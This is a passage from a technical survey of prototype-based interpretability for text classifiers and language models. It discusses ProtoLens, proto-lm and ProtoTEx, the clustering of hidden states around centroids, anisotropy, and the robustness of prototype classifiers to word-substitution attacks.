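In one negative film review, ProtoLens picked out a span about cheap special effects. The span matched a prototype illustrated by complaints about unconvincing effects, with a similarity of 0.657 and a weight of −0.956, so it contributed −0.63. The span "there was no character development" contributed −0.50 through a prototype for dull, incoherent films. The third and last span, "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours", contributed −0.55 by matching complaints from viewers who had to force themselves to sit through a film. On its own, that span could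 equally describe a film the viewer couldn't stop watching.

The table compares the three systems with DistilBERT, a language-model classifier without prototypes. The ProtoLens figures come from Wei and Zhu and the rest from Hong and colleagues, so small differences may reflect different experimental setups.

| Reviews | DistilBERT | ProSeNet | ProtoryNet, frozen encoder | ProtoryNet, trained encoder | ProtoLens |
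|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 93.1% | 86.3% | 87.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Amazon products | 94.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 93.7% |
| Yelp businesses | 96.7% | 93.2% | 94.1% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Hotels | 97.6% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| Steam games | 95.5% | 83.4% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens beat every system they compared it with, but their figures for ProtoryNet match its weaker version, which has a frozen encoder. Against the stronger version, ProtoLens is ahead on three datasets, level on one and behind on one. Their baseline without prototypes was also weak. On film reviews it scored 84.6%, while a classifier based on word counts scored 87.7%. DistilBERT was more accurate than ProtoLens on all five datasets. ProtoLens therefore offers finer explanations but slightly lower accuracy.

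All three systems sort reviews into positive and negative, which current language models can do from a short instruction. The systems are mainly of interest today for the units of text they use as prototypes.

### One review at four levels

A short film review might read: "The trailer looked wonderful. This is not a good film, but it is a great cure for insomnia." The second sentence contains a negation and a joke. The matches below are invented but plausible for their units.

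| Unit | Possible match | What a reader could learn | What the reader could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | A review by someone whom a good trailer misled | The review describes a disappointment | Which words decided the verdict |
| Sentence | "I fell asleep halfway through" | The review turns negative after the trailer | Whether the negation or the joke mattered |
| Span | "a great cure" matched with "a great film" | Part of the review resembles praise | The words "not" and "insomnia" |
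| Token position | Other texts that have just mentioned "a cure for" | Why "insomnia" was a likely next word | What the reviewer thought of the film |

The span explanation is the most precise and the most misleading. A different span from the same sentence, "not a good film", would include the negation. The joke is harder to preserve because "a great cure for insomnia" contains no criticism and would be praise in a review of sleeping pills. Only the word "film" makes it an insult, so a system that masks that word before encoding the span removes the evidence that the phrase is negative.

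A decoder's hidden state has a different limitation. The state at "for" can reflect the earlier "film" and "not", but it serves to predict the next token, so a prototype at this level represents a token in its context and the continuations it favors. In an example from Ley and colleagues, after the words "can be fixed with a little", one prototype favored "bit" and another favored "love" and "care". Neither describes the story's overall topic or sentiment. If a user asks a chatbot whether the film review is positive, the verdict is itself a next token, so a prototype at that position could concern sentiment. The appropriate prototype for a text therefore depends on which prediction we want to explain.

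### Which resemblance counted?

Even after we choose a unit, a match can mean several things. Two sentences can be similar in topic, syntax, sentiment or likely next word, and a retrieved example doesn't show which similarity produced the match. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in search engines and other systems that compare text vectors, where a single similarity score may reflect shared meaning, a related subject, relevance to a query or merely shared words.

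*C-STS* (2023) expresses the ambiguity as a formula. If two texts $s_1$ and $s_2$ can be compared in several separate respects, their overall similarity is

$$\text{sim}(s_1,s_2)=\sum_i w_i\,\text{sim}_i(s_1,s_2),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of respect $i$. People who rate the similarity of sentences each use their own weights and don't report them. A network's similarity score hides its priorities in much the same way.

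Suppose we look for the nearest match to "This is not a good film, but it is a great cure for insomnia." The candidates are "This is a good film, and it is a great cure for sadness" and "We left the play at the interval." If we give each candidate made-up scores for similarity in three respects, which one is nearer depends entirely on how we weight those respects.

| Candidate | Topic | Wording | Sentiment | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 |
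|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good film, cure for sadness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Left the play | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

ProtoryNet's matches suggest that even a network trained on sentiment doesn't reliably give sentiment a large weight. The network matched the sentence about terrible service to one about terrible food, which has the same sentiment but a different topic. The same trained network matched the sentence about a pricey but worthwhile restaurant to a complaint about money, which has the same topic but the opposite sentiment.

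Naming the respect in which two texts are similar helps only if people agree on what it covers. C-STS pairs each comparison with a written condition that names the aspect to judge. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) reannotated its validation set in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* and found discrepancies on 55% of the items. They blame errors in the original labels, poorly defined conditions and an unclear task description. Better instructions might therefore remove much of the disagreement, but a phrase such as "similar in tone" may not have one obvious reading.

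### The illusion of a single meaning

Showing readers several examples and letting them find what the examples share can lead to a confident wrong answer, as Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For individual neurons in BERT, meaning single numbers within its hidden states, they collected the sentences that activated each one most. In one collection of text, those sentences could suggest a single, simple concept, while in another they suggested a different one. The neuron's activation was far more complex than either concept suggested.

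Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's space and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection. As a toy example of how the two combine, suppose that a neuron's activation is the first of two coordinates. The sentences with the highest activation are sports results at about (5, 4) in a collection of news, and descriptions of weather at about (5, −4) in a collection of novels. Sentences near each other in the space tend to have similar meanings, so each group looks coherent. Someone who sees only one collection would call this a sports neuron or a weather neuron, depending on which collection it was.

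The same effect occurs for linear combinations of neurons, so rotating the axes, as InfoDisent and EPIC do for images, would not by itself prevent it. Prototypes that use distance should be less affected. In the toy case, a prototype at (5, 4) is close to the sports results and 8 units from the weather. But this protection depends on close matches, because two texts can each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the same prototype and still be at right angles to each other. Showing only the nearest training example would hide this variety.

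### Attempts to make the resemblance clear

The sentence classifier in *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) learns one non-negative weight for each dimension of the vectors, so that the comparison can ignore information irrelevant to the class. This is equivalent to multiplying each number in both vectors by the square root of its dimension's weight and then taking the ordinary cosine similarity, so a dimension with a weight of 0 has no effect.

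With BERT as the encoder, the weights raised accuracy on news topics from 78.7% to 86.1%. Across encoders, datasets and similarity measures, they helped in 13 of 16 comparisons. But the dimensions of a sentence vector have no readable labels, so a reader can't tell from the weights what a match is based on.

Fanconi and colleagues therefore also highlight words in both the input and the prototype. They delete up to ten words, one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal lowers the similarity most. They then highlight the smallest set of words that accounts for at least 75% of the total drop. The highlighted words in a prototype can change with the input, because the same stored review may resemble one text for its complaint about acting and another for its complaint about the plot.

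They tested the highlights on film reviews. Removing the highlighted words from the input lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.9 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for an earlier method that selects words. Keeping only the highlighted words lowered it by 2.6 points, compared with 5.8 for the earlier method. This is good evidence that the highlighted input words mattered, but the test did not cover the words highlighted in the prototype. The method also has to run the encoder many times for each explanation. Highlights can leave the meaning ambiguous, too. If "great" is highlighted in both texts, it may be because both are enthusiastic or because both are sarcastic.

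Several examples per prototype can rule out some readings. ProtoLens shows three sentences for each prototype. If they concern acting, music and plot, the prototype probably doesn't represent acting. But examples often share more than one property. The three sentences for one of ProtoLens's negative prototypes all criticize a film and begin with "It". Wei and Zhu interpret such prototypes by their content, which is reasonable for a sentiment classifier, but the examples alone don't rule out the grammatical pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets. Three examples from different kinds of text would be more informative than ten from one collection.

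Another approach builds the respects into the vector. Opitz and colleagues describe S3BERT, which trains separate parts of a sentence vector to represent aspects such as negation, number and who did what to whom. "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have an overall similarity of 0.76, and the breakdown shows that their shared concepts raise the score while the different numbers lower it. Compared with highlighting, this shows more directly which likeness counted, but someone has to choose the aspects in advance. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) instead describes removing the content a text shares with a reference text before comparing what is left. For film reviews, this might keep the shared subject from making every review look alike.

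Generated labels are the easiest remedy to read. Ley and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 name each prototype from the tokens the prototype favors and summaries of its nearest contexts. They describe the results as lightweight summaries of surface behavior. A label gives only one of a prototype's possible readings. In an example from *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), a hotel guest complains of a few cold pastries but praises the coffee. The sentence matches a prototype labeled "Breakfast", which adds 0.45 points to the positive class. The label correctly names the topic but doesn't explain why a sentence about breakfast should count in the hotel's favor.

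## Do the hidden states of ordinary language models already cluster around prototypes?

All the review classifiers above learned their prototypes in training. We could instead look for prototypes in an ordinary language model if its hidden states already clustered around recognizable centers, and they do, though loosely. The average hidden state before a given word is a useful guide to that word, but individual states lie far from the average and often lean toward other words.

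The most detailed evidence comes from Avidan and colleagues, who measured the same geometry in 36 pretrained networks for images, sound and text without retraining any of them.

### Classifying by centroid

For text, they used TinyStories, simple children's stories generated by language models. Each class is a noun, verb or other content word with its inflected forms, so "say", "says" and "said" count as one class. They kept 320 words that occur at least 1,000 times. In a decoder, an example of "cookie" is the hidden state at the token just before "cookie", which the model uses to predict the word. In an encoder, it is the hidden state at the position where they masked the word.

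The classifier uses the centroid $c_\mu$ of each class $\mu$, shortened or stretched to length 1 and written $\hat c_\mu$. A hidden state $x$ gets the score $\hat c_\mu\cdot x$ for each class, and the highest score wins. Two further quantities describe the spread of a class $k$ around its centroid:

$$R^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-c_k\rVert^2}{\lVert c_k\rVert^2},\qquad \sigma_\mu^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[((x-c_k)\cdot\hat c_\mu)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-c_k\rVert^2}$$

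The class radius $R$ is the typical distance between an example and its class centroid, relative to the length of the centroid. The quantity $\sigma_\mu^2$ is the share of a class's within-class variance that lies along the centroid of class $\mu$, where $\mu$ can be the same class or a rival.

Suppose "cookie" has two examples, (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0). Their centroid is (1, 0, 0) and each is 2 away from it, so $R=2$. The centroid of "cake" points in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The first example scores 1 for "cookie" and 2.2 for "cake", so the classifier misclassifies it. Both examples deviate from their centroid by 1.6 along the "cake" direction, so the variance share of "cake" is $1.6^2/2^2=0.64$.

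### The rotation test

Rotating the two deviations toward the third axis changes the examples to (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2). The radius is still 2 and neither centroid has moved, but both examples now score 1 for "cookie" and 0.6 for "cake". Avidan and colleagues rotated the deviations in real representations, using a separate random rotation for each class. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100% in DINOv3 7B, an image network with 7 billion parameters, and to almost 100% in the language models.

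The classifier's errors therefore depend on the direction in which examples spread, and a large radius or a pair of similar centroids is not enough to cause them. In the decoder Qwen3-32B, about 3% of a word's variance lies along the centroid of its strongest rival. An even spread over the model's 5,120 dimensions would put only 0.02% there. After a random rotation, the spread is roughly this even, and the theory predicts errors only at a radius of about 20. The measured radii stay below 5, so near-perfect accuracy after rotation was almost guaranteed.

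The test can't be used to improve a classifier, because choosing the rotation requires knowing the correct class. It also doesn't show that a language model uses centroids to make its predictions, since the rotated states never passed through the rest of the network. The rotation removes useful information, too. After "She ate a", a state that leans from "cookie" toward "cake" may correctly represent that either word could come next. The rotation erases the possibility of "cake", and the test counts this as an avoided error.

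### Images and words side by side

| Measure | DINOv3 7B, images | Qwen3-32B, next word |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 1,000 | 320 |
| Accuracy of the centroid classifier | 85.5% | 56.6% |
| Average class radius | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| Spread along own centroid, divided by spread along strongest rival's | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| Cosine similarity to strongest rival's centroid | 0.29 | 0.50 |

For a class with a radius of 2.20, the centroid accounts for only $1/(1+2.20^2)$, or 17%, of the average squared length of a hidden state. With a radius of 1.50, it accounts for 31%, so even the image classes are fairly loose. But images of one class vary twice as much along their own centroid as along the strongest rival's, whereas in Qwen3-32B the two amounts of variation are about equal.

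Each class also has more rivals in the language models. For each example, Avidan and colleagues recorded which wrong class scored highest. In DINOv3 7B, about 14 wrong classes accounted for 90% of the examples in a class. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-13B, between 32 and 36 wrong classes did, although these models chose among a third as many classes.

Most of the rivals make sense. Leopards compete with snow leopards and jaguars, and "forest" competes with "park" and "garden". The rivals of "smile" include "reply", "nod" and "say", probably because all four can follow a character's name in a story. A centroid for the next word therefore mixes meaning with grammatical role.

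Larger models don't form tighter groups. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the average radius grew from 1.98 to 2.20, while accuracy rose from 40.6% to 56.6%. Accuracy improved because the direction of the spread shifted away from the rivals.

### How much of the gap belongs to the task?

A photograph of a leopard has one correct label, but the beginning of a sentence can often continue with different words. Wu and Papyan (2024) give an example from the same children's stories in *Linguistic Collapse*. More than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma. Given only those four words, the best possible strategy is to always predict the comma, which is wrong a quarter of the time.

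The masked models process the same stories and the same 320 words, but they are given the text on both sides of the missing word. BERT-large reached 71.0%, ModernBERT-large 73.4% and RoBERTa-large 76.7%. All three are far smaller than Qwen3-32B. Between 12 and 16 rivals covered 90% of their examples, about as many as in vision. Encoders and decoders are also trained differently, which could explain some of the difference, but the comparison suggests that much of the gap between the image and next-word results comes from uncertainty about the word.

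Another possibility is that centroids are a poor way to read a language model. To test this, Avidan and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier on the same representations and compared its accuracy with that of the centroids on held-out examples. The table adds the classifier's average gain to the centroids' average accuracy, so the resulting figures are approximate.

| Family | Centroids | Gain from a trained classifier | Approximate total | Correlation across classes |
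|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks | 81.2% | 4.7 points | 86% | 0.87 |
| Decoders | 52.2% | 6.3 points | 59% | 0.76 |
| Masked models | 71.5% | 12.1 points | 84% | 0.58 |

Decoders perform far worse than image networks even with a trained classifier, so the use of centroids explains little of that gap. Masked models nearly match image networks when a trained classifier replaces the centroids. The last column shows how well the two methods agree on which classes are easy, and agreement is weakest for masked models. Avidan and colleagues leave the reason open. The results for masked models are awkward for prototype-based text classifiers, many of which are built on encoders such as BERT.

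The results may not carry over to ordinary text. The stories use a vocabulary of around 1,500 words that a child might know, and the test leaves out rare words, punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", which make up much of what a chatbot generates. The classes are also individual words, so none of these experiments tests whether a concept such as sarcasm or medical advice has its own center.

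### Why the groups are loose

In image classifiers trained until they make almost no errors on their training data, the hidden states of each class's examples converge almost to their centroid, which is called neural collapse. Wu and Papyan looked for it in small decoders that they trained on TinyStories, with up to 205 million parameters and 29,233 possible next tokens. The models moved only part of the way toward collapse. Choosing the token with the nearest centroid matched the language-model head's choice far more often than chance, but the centroids didn't line up with the corresponding rows of the head. A prototype based on a token's centroid, which describes the contexts before the token, would therefore differ from one based on its row, which is the direction that raises the token's score.

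Abrahao (2026) argues in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the remaining spread is stored information. In 13 of 14 pretrained decoders, 79% to 91% of the variance in hidden states was among contexts followed by the same token. The rest came from differences between tokens and between broad categories of tokens. The average radius in Qwen3-32B implies a share of about 83%, which is within that range even though the two studies used different texts and methods.

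Part of the argument is a proof. Suppose that "tea" and "coffee" share one prototype and the context determines which of them comes next. The head is linear, so the hidden states must vary along the difference between the two words' rows in the head. If $D$ is the average squared distance of the states from their common center, then

$$D\ \ge\ \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{B^2}\,I$$

where $\bar q$ is the average probability of "tea" when the choice is between the two, $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the rows, and $I$ measures how much the context reveals about the choice. With $\bar q=0.5$, $B=2$ and $I=0.5$, the spread must be at least 0.5. If the context reveals nothing, the minimum is zero.

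The proof covers only pairs of tokens, and the minimum variance it requires is low. In 286 pairs from real models, the variance along the difference between the rows was typically 21 times that minimum. Two tight clumps, one before "tea" and one before "coffee", would also satisfy the inequality. The inequality therefore rules out a tight group for "hot drinks" but doesn't explain why the states before "tea" alone are so spread out. This is probably because each state also has to represent the probabilities of all the other tokens. "Tea" may be almost certain in one context and unlikely in another.

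Abrahao also tested whether tokens fall into natural categories, using k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups. Abrahao ran it on the average hidden state for each token, and then on random clouds of points with the same overall shape. The groups in the real data stood out only 1.1 to 1.75 times as strongly as those in the random clouds. This comparison understates the structure, because real categories stretch the data in certain directions and the random clouds are stretched the same way. Still, k-means divides any cloud into groups, so the fact that it finds groups in a language model's hidden states is weak evidence of natural categories.

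Results differ on how model size affects clustering. Wu and Papyan found much less spread within classes in larger models, whereas Abrahao found no consistent trend and Avidan and colleagues found a slight increase. Wu and Papyan's measure divides by an extra power of the distance between centroids, and Abrahao traced a false scaling trend in earlier work to a measure of this kind, so the two later results are probably a better guide to pretrained models.

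### Nearby states share continuations

Even if the groups are loose, hidden states that lie very close together could still have similar continuations. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, tested this by adding a memory to a finished decoder. They ran the model over its training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, and stored the hidden state at each position with the token that came next. For a new context, the system finds the 1,024 stored states nearest to the current one. Each votes for its own next token with weight $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the squared distance. The system then combines the votes with the model's own prediction:

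$$p(y)=\lambda\,p_{\text{neighbors}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(y)$$

One test passage, about a New Zealand team's rugby tour, breaks off after "a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The model gave that word a probability of 12.4%, while the neighbors gave it 99.8% because the closest stored passage was about the same tour. With $\lambda=0.25$, the best setting on this dataset, the combined probability is about 34%. Other stored passages also contained "impact on the", followed by "district" or "game", but they were too far away to have much effect on the prediction.

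The memory reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. A memory based on matching word sequences gave only a small fraction of this improvement, so the hidden states capture more than shared wording.

The results from Khandelwal and colleagues are good evidence for the assumption behind every retrieved example, that a short distance between hidden states is meaningful, but much weaker evidence for prototypes. They stored every position in the training text, and the predictions kept improving as they used more neighbors. The memory helped most with names, facts and near-duplicate sentences, which a prototype that averages thousands of contexts would blur.

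### Which layer to use

Khandelwal and colleagues got better results with the inputs to the last feed-forward step than with the last hidden state, which seems the natural place for prototypes because the language-model head uses it directly. On validation data, the model's perplexity was 17.96 without the memory, 17.07 with distances between last hidden states, and 16.06 with distances between the inputs to that step. They suggest that the feed-forward step focuses on the prediction, while attention does more to represent the context.

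Avidan and colleagues found a similar pattern with centroids. In most of the decoders, accuracy peaked one to three layers before the end. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 56.6% after layer 61 of 64 to 47.0% after the last layer. The groups became harder to tell apart over these layers even though their average radius shrank slightly, from 2.20 to 2.10. The ratio of the spread along a word's own centroid to the spread along the strongest rival's centroid fell from 1.01 to 0.75. In the image networks, by contrast, the last layer had the best accuracy or close to it.

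A plausible explanation is that the last layers turn a description of the context into scores for the whole vocabulary, including tokens outside the 320 classes. Avidan and colleagues measured the change in geometry but did not test its cause. The change creates a trade-off in choosing where to add prototypes to a decoder. At the last layer, a sum of prototypes splits exactly into each prototype's contribution to each token's logit. Three layers earlier, the groups are easier to distinguish, but the model still applies nonlinear calculations before it produces the logits.

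### Uneven directions and outlier dimensions

A similarity score can also mislead because hidden states don't spread evenly in all directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that two random words in GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share the same large first number. If we subtract their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and their similarity is −1.

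Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy, and it also occurs in more recent models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), the average similarity between random hidden states exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model in five families. An input and a prototype could therefore have a similarity of 0.85 even if they are unrelated. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of random pairs. After a correction of this kind, a single direction explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors across contexts. Ethayarajh took this as evidence that a word's senses do not correspond to a fixed set of vectors, although many small groups pointing in different directions would give a similar figure.

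A few dimensions with very large values often cause much of the problem. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel call them rogue dimensions and show that they respond strongly to periods and the first position in a text. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, any two tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99. A prototype built from such vectors could represent "first token" even though its nearest examples appear to share a topic. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models.

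Highly uneven hidden states can make comparisons between models unreliable. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how 12 models arrange emotions, using the cosine similarities between their representations. The arrangement in the base version of Gemma-3 1B had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with those in the other models. The paper attributes this to noise in the model's highly uneven hidden states rather than to a different understanding of emotions.

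Subtracting the average vector removes a shared offset, but a dimension that varies widely still dominates both distances and cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel address this by standardizing each dimension, as *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes in its review. Standardizing subtracts a dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation, so every dimension varies by the same amount. Avidan and colleagues standardized the hidden states before computing any centroids, so their accuracies may not hold for raw hidden states. Scaling also mattered for Khandelwal and colleagues, whose best perplexity, 16.06, used states that the model had just normalized. The same states before normalization gave 17.06.

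Rescaling doesn't show what makes two hidden states similar. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, represented each question and each possible answer by the hidden state at its last token, then chose the answer with the highest cosine similarity to the question. This method was right 25.8% of the time with one small model and 27.0% with another, compared with 25.0% for guessing. A prompt asking for a one-word summary raised the figure to 34.0% for Qwen3-8B, and training two small networks to compare the resulting vectors raised it to 46.0%. The frozen states therefore contained information about the right answers that their raw cosine similarity did not capture.

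## Can a text classifier built on a language model explain itself with prototypes?

Training can rearrange a language model's hidden states until the distance between them reflects the task, so a classifier does not have to rely on their raw similarity. In 2022 and 2023, several groups replaced the output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer of prototypes and trained the two together on labeled texts. The language models were mostly BERT and its relatives, with about 110 million to 400 million parameters, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The designs are still instructive, because an explanation can inaccurately describe the calculation even when the classifier uses its prototypes.

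### How proto-lm classifies a text

Xie and colleagues built proto-lm on BERT, RoBERTa and BART. Unlike ProtoryNet and the ProtoLens system of Wei and Zhu, proto-lm compares whole texts, so it has to reduce the hidden states of all the tokens to one vector. A small network scores each token's hidden state $h_t$, and softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1. The vector for the text is the weighted average:

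$$S=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The same weights determine which words proto-lm highlights in its explanations.

Every class has the same number of prototypes, for example 500 each in a two-class task. proto-lm computes the distance from $S$ to each prototype and inverts it to get a similarity. As in ProtoPNet, a linear layer turns the similarities into logits, with weights that start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the others. In proto-lm, training adjusts these weights along with everything else.

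Suppose the review is "slow yet absorbing". The hidden states at "slow" and "absorbing" are (2, 0) and (0, 2), with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and "yet" has a weight of 0. The vector for the review is then (0.5, 1.5). A positive prototype at (0.5, 1) is 0.5 away and a negative prototype at (1.5, 1.5) is 1 away, so their similarities to the review are 2 and 1. With the starting weights, the positive class scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the negative class scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the probability that the review is positive is 82%.

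The training objective has three terms, with weights that add up to 1. The first penalizes wrong answers. The second, cohesion, is the average squared distance from a text to the $K$ prototypes of its own class that are farthest from it, so training pulls distant prototypes in. The third, separation, rewards distance from the $K$ nearest prototypes of other classes. Xie and colleagues got the best results when the term for wrong answers had a weight of only 0.1 to 0.3. On film reviews, raising this weight above 0.3 lowered accuracy and made the prototypes closest to a test review less relevant to it. Without any penalty for wrong answers, the prototypes were useless for classification.

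After training, proto-lm labels each prototype with the closest training text of the same class. One test review said a film "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002". The labels of the five prototypes closest to that review included "utterly absorbing" and "the film's intimate camera work".

### Accuracy and repeated labels

The table compares proto-lm with the same language models fitted with an ordinary output layer. In each cell, the plain model comes first.

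| Task | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | BART-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film-review excerpts, two classes (SST-2) | 93.2% → 93.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% | 96.6% → 97.0% |
| Same, five classes (SST-5) | 54.9% → 55.3% | 57.9% → 58.0% | |
| Sentiment of full film reviews (IMDb) | 91.3% → 91.5% | 95.6% → 95.8% | |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 90.2% → 90.5% | 94.7% → 94.6% | 94.9% → 94.2% |
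| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 84.6% → 84.0% | 90.2% → 90.1% | 90.2% → 89.3% |
| Same, with far less training data (RTE) | 66.4% → 68.1% | 86.6% → 88.6% | 87.0% → 89.2% |

Xie and colleagues ran 32 such comparisons with five language models. They found proto-lm more accurate in 20, equally accurate in three and less accurate in nine, where it trailed by at most 0.9 points. They conclude that interpretability and performance do not conflict. The evidence is a little too weak for that conclusion, because they tuned proto-lm for each task and took most of the figures for the plain models from earlier papers.

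Their biomedical results were also mixed. When the models sorted cancer abstracts by topic, prototypes raised the F1 score of PubMedBERT, an encoder, from 82.3 to 83.2 but lowered that of BioGPT, a decoder, from 85.1 to 82.8. F1 combines the share of the right cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are right. On a small test where the models rated how similar two sentences are, prototypes increased both models' error.

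Accuracy rose with the number of prototypes up to about 1,000 and then leveled off. But 1,000 prototypes are only useful as explanations if they are labeled with different training texts. Xie and colleagues call a prototype unique if no other prototype has the same nearest training text. They trained proto-lm on RoBERTa-large with 500 prototypes per class and varied $K$ from 1 to 500. The share of unique prototypes was highest at $K=1$ and fell sharply as $K$ increased, while accuracy rose slightly.

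The cohesion term explains the loss. At $K=500$, it pulls every prototype toward every text of its class, and therefore toward the class centroid, the point with the smallest average squared distance to those texts. The other terms counteract this pull, but prototypes that cluster around one point will tend to share their nearest texts. A user could then see the same review several times in one explanation, each time with a different similarity score.

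### ProtoTEx and classes defined by absence

Das and colleagues ran into the same crowding with ProtoTEx. They trained it to detect propaganda in a collection of 21,230 sentences from news articles, where 35% of the sentences contained some. ProtoTEx had 20 prototypes, and they looked up the five training sentences closest to each one. The 100 results included only 17 different sentences.

Normalizing the distances raised the number to 88. Normalization standardizes the distances, so 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The output layer therefore receives large differences between prototypes even when they are all about equally far away.

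Unlike sentiment classification, propaganda detection also has a class with no clear typical example. A sentence is propaganda because it contains something such as name-calling or exaggeration, and harmless sentences have nothing in common except that they lack these features. ProtoTEx uses a single negative prototype for the whole harmless class and 19 prototypes for propaganda.

Training alternates between two steps. One step moves the prototypes toward the training sentences while the language model stays fixed. The other adjusts the language model and the output weights to move the sentences toward the prototypes. Both steps also alternate between the classes and ignore the distances between sentences of one class and prototypes of the other, which lets the harmless sentences form their own cluster.

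| Classifier | F1, harmless | F1, propaganda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTEx | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| ProtoTEx without normalization | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Simple version without the negative prototype | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Nearest neighbors in BART-large | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Plain BART-large also averaged 0.75, so adding prototypes didn't lower the average here. The simple version lacks both the alternating training and the negative prototype, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

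The negative prototype helps ProtoTEx classify sentences more than it helps explain the classifications. For a test sentence about a scandal that had "set off a feeding frenzy", ProtoTEx retrieved several training sentences, including one about an investigation that many Americans see as a witch hunt. This comparison helps a reader notice the loaded language. For a harmless sentence, however, ProtoTEx can only retrieve other harmless sentences, perhaps on unrelated subjects. The reader learns that the sentence resembles ordinary news, but not which signs of propaganda were missing.

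*ProtoSiTex* (Nareti and Adak, 2025) applies prototypes to texts that can have several labels at once. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu train a separate prototype model to imitate a large language model.

### Are prototype classifiers harder to fool?

Small changes in wording might affect a classifier less if it compares a text with typical cases. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, tested this on film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. They added prototypes to BERT, BART and ELECTRA and ran five automatic attacks, which swap words for near-synonyms or alter their spelling until the predicted class changes. One attack, TextFooler, succeeded against plain BERT in 99.9% of attempts on film reviews and 88.8% on news. With prototypes, these rates fell to 79.8% and 70.5%.

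But these results use the best settings. Sourati and colleagues chose the most robust of 270 possible combinations for each encoder, whereas the plain models had no such settings to choose from. In another test, which used altered texts that had already fooled other models, the prototype classifiers were more accurate than the plain ones in 93.7% of comparisons with the best settings, but in 31.2% when the results were averaged over all settings. Direct attacks still succeeded less often on average against the prototype classifiers, so some of the benefit remains. Training the plain models on altered texts worked better than adding prototypes in 71.2% of comparisons, although it requires a supply of such texts.

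The classifiers were easier to fool when they had only two prototypes, or when training strongly penalized texts that lay far from every prototype. Penalizing prototypes that lay far from every training text had no clear effect. A designer can therefore keep prototypes close to training texts without losing robustness, but should be careful about forcing the texts into tight clusters.

In one example, an attack on an entry about a sixth-century Welsh saint replaced "saint" with "street". The two most influential prototypes changed from ones for people to ones for places, and the prediction changed with them. Sourati and colleagues present this as a case where prototypes help explain an error. But they also observe that their prototypes mostly reflected the class labels of the nearest training texts. The new prototypes therefore give little information beyond the new prediction, and they don't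 explain why changing one word moved the text so far.

### The closest prototype can matter least

The designers of proto-lm later helped write the most direct criticism of it. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that the explanations of proto-lm and ProtoTEx are not faithful. Part of their argument is that both systems are presented as showing the most influential prototypes but actually show the closest ones. The output layer multiplies each prototype's similarity by a class weight, so its influence depends on both. The invented example below has three prototypes and two classes. The last column shows how much each prototype adds to the positive class's lead over the negative class.

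| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for positive | Weight for negative | Adds to positive | Adds to negative | Adds to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.04 | −0.60 | 0.64 |
| Total | | | | 1.44 | −0.18 | 1.62 |

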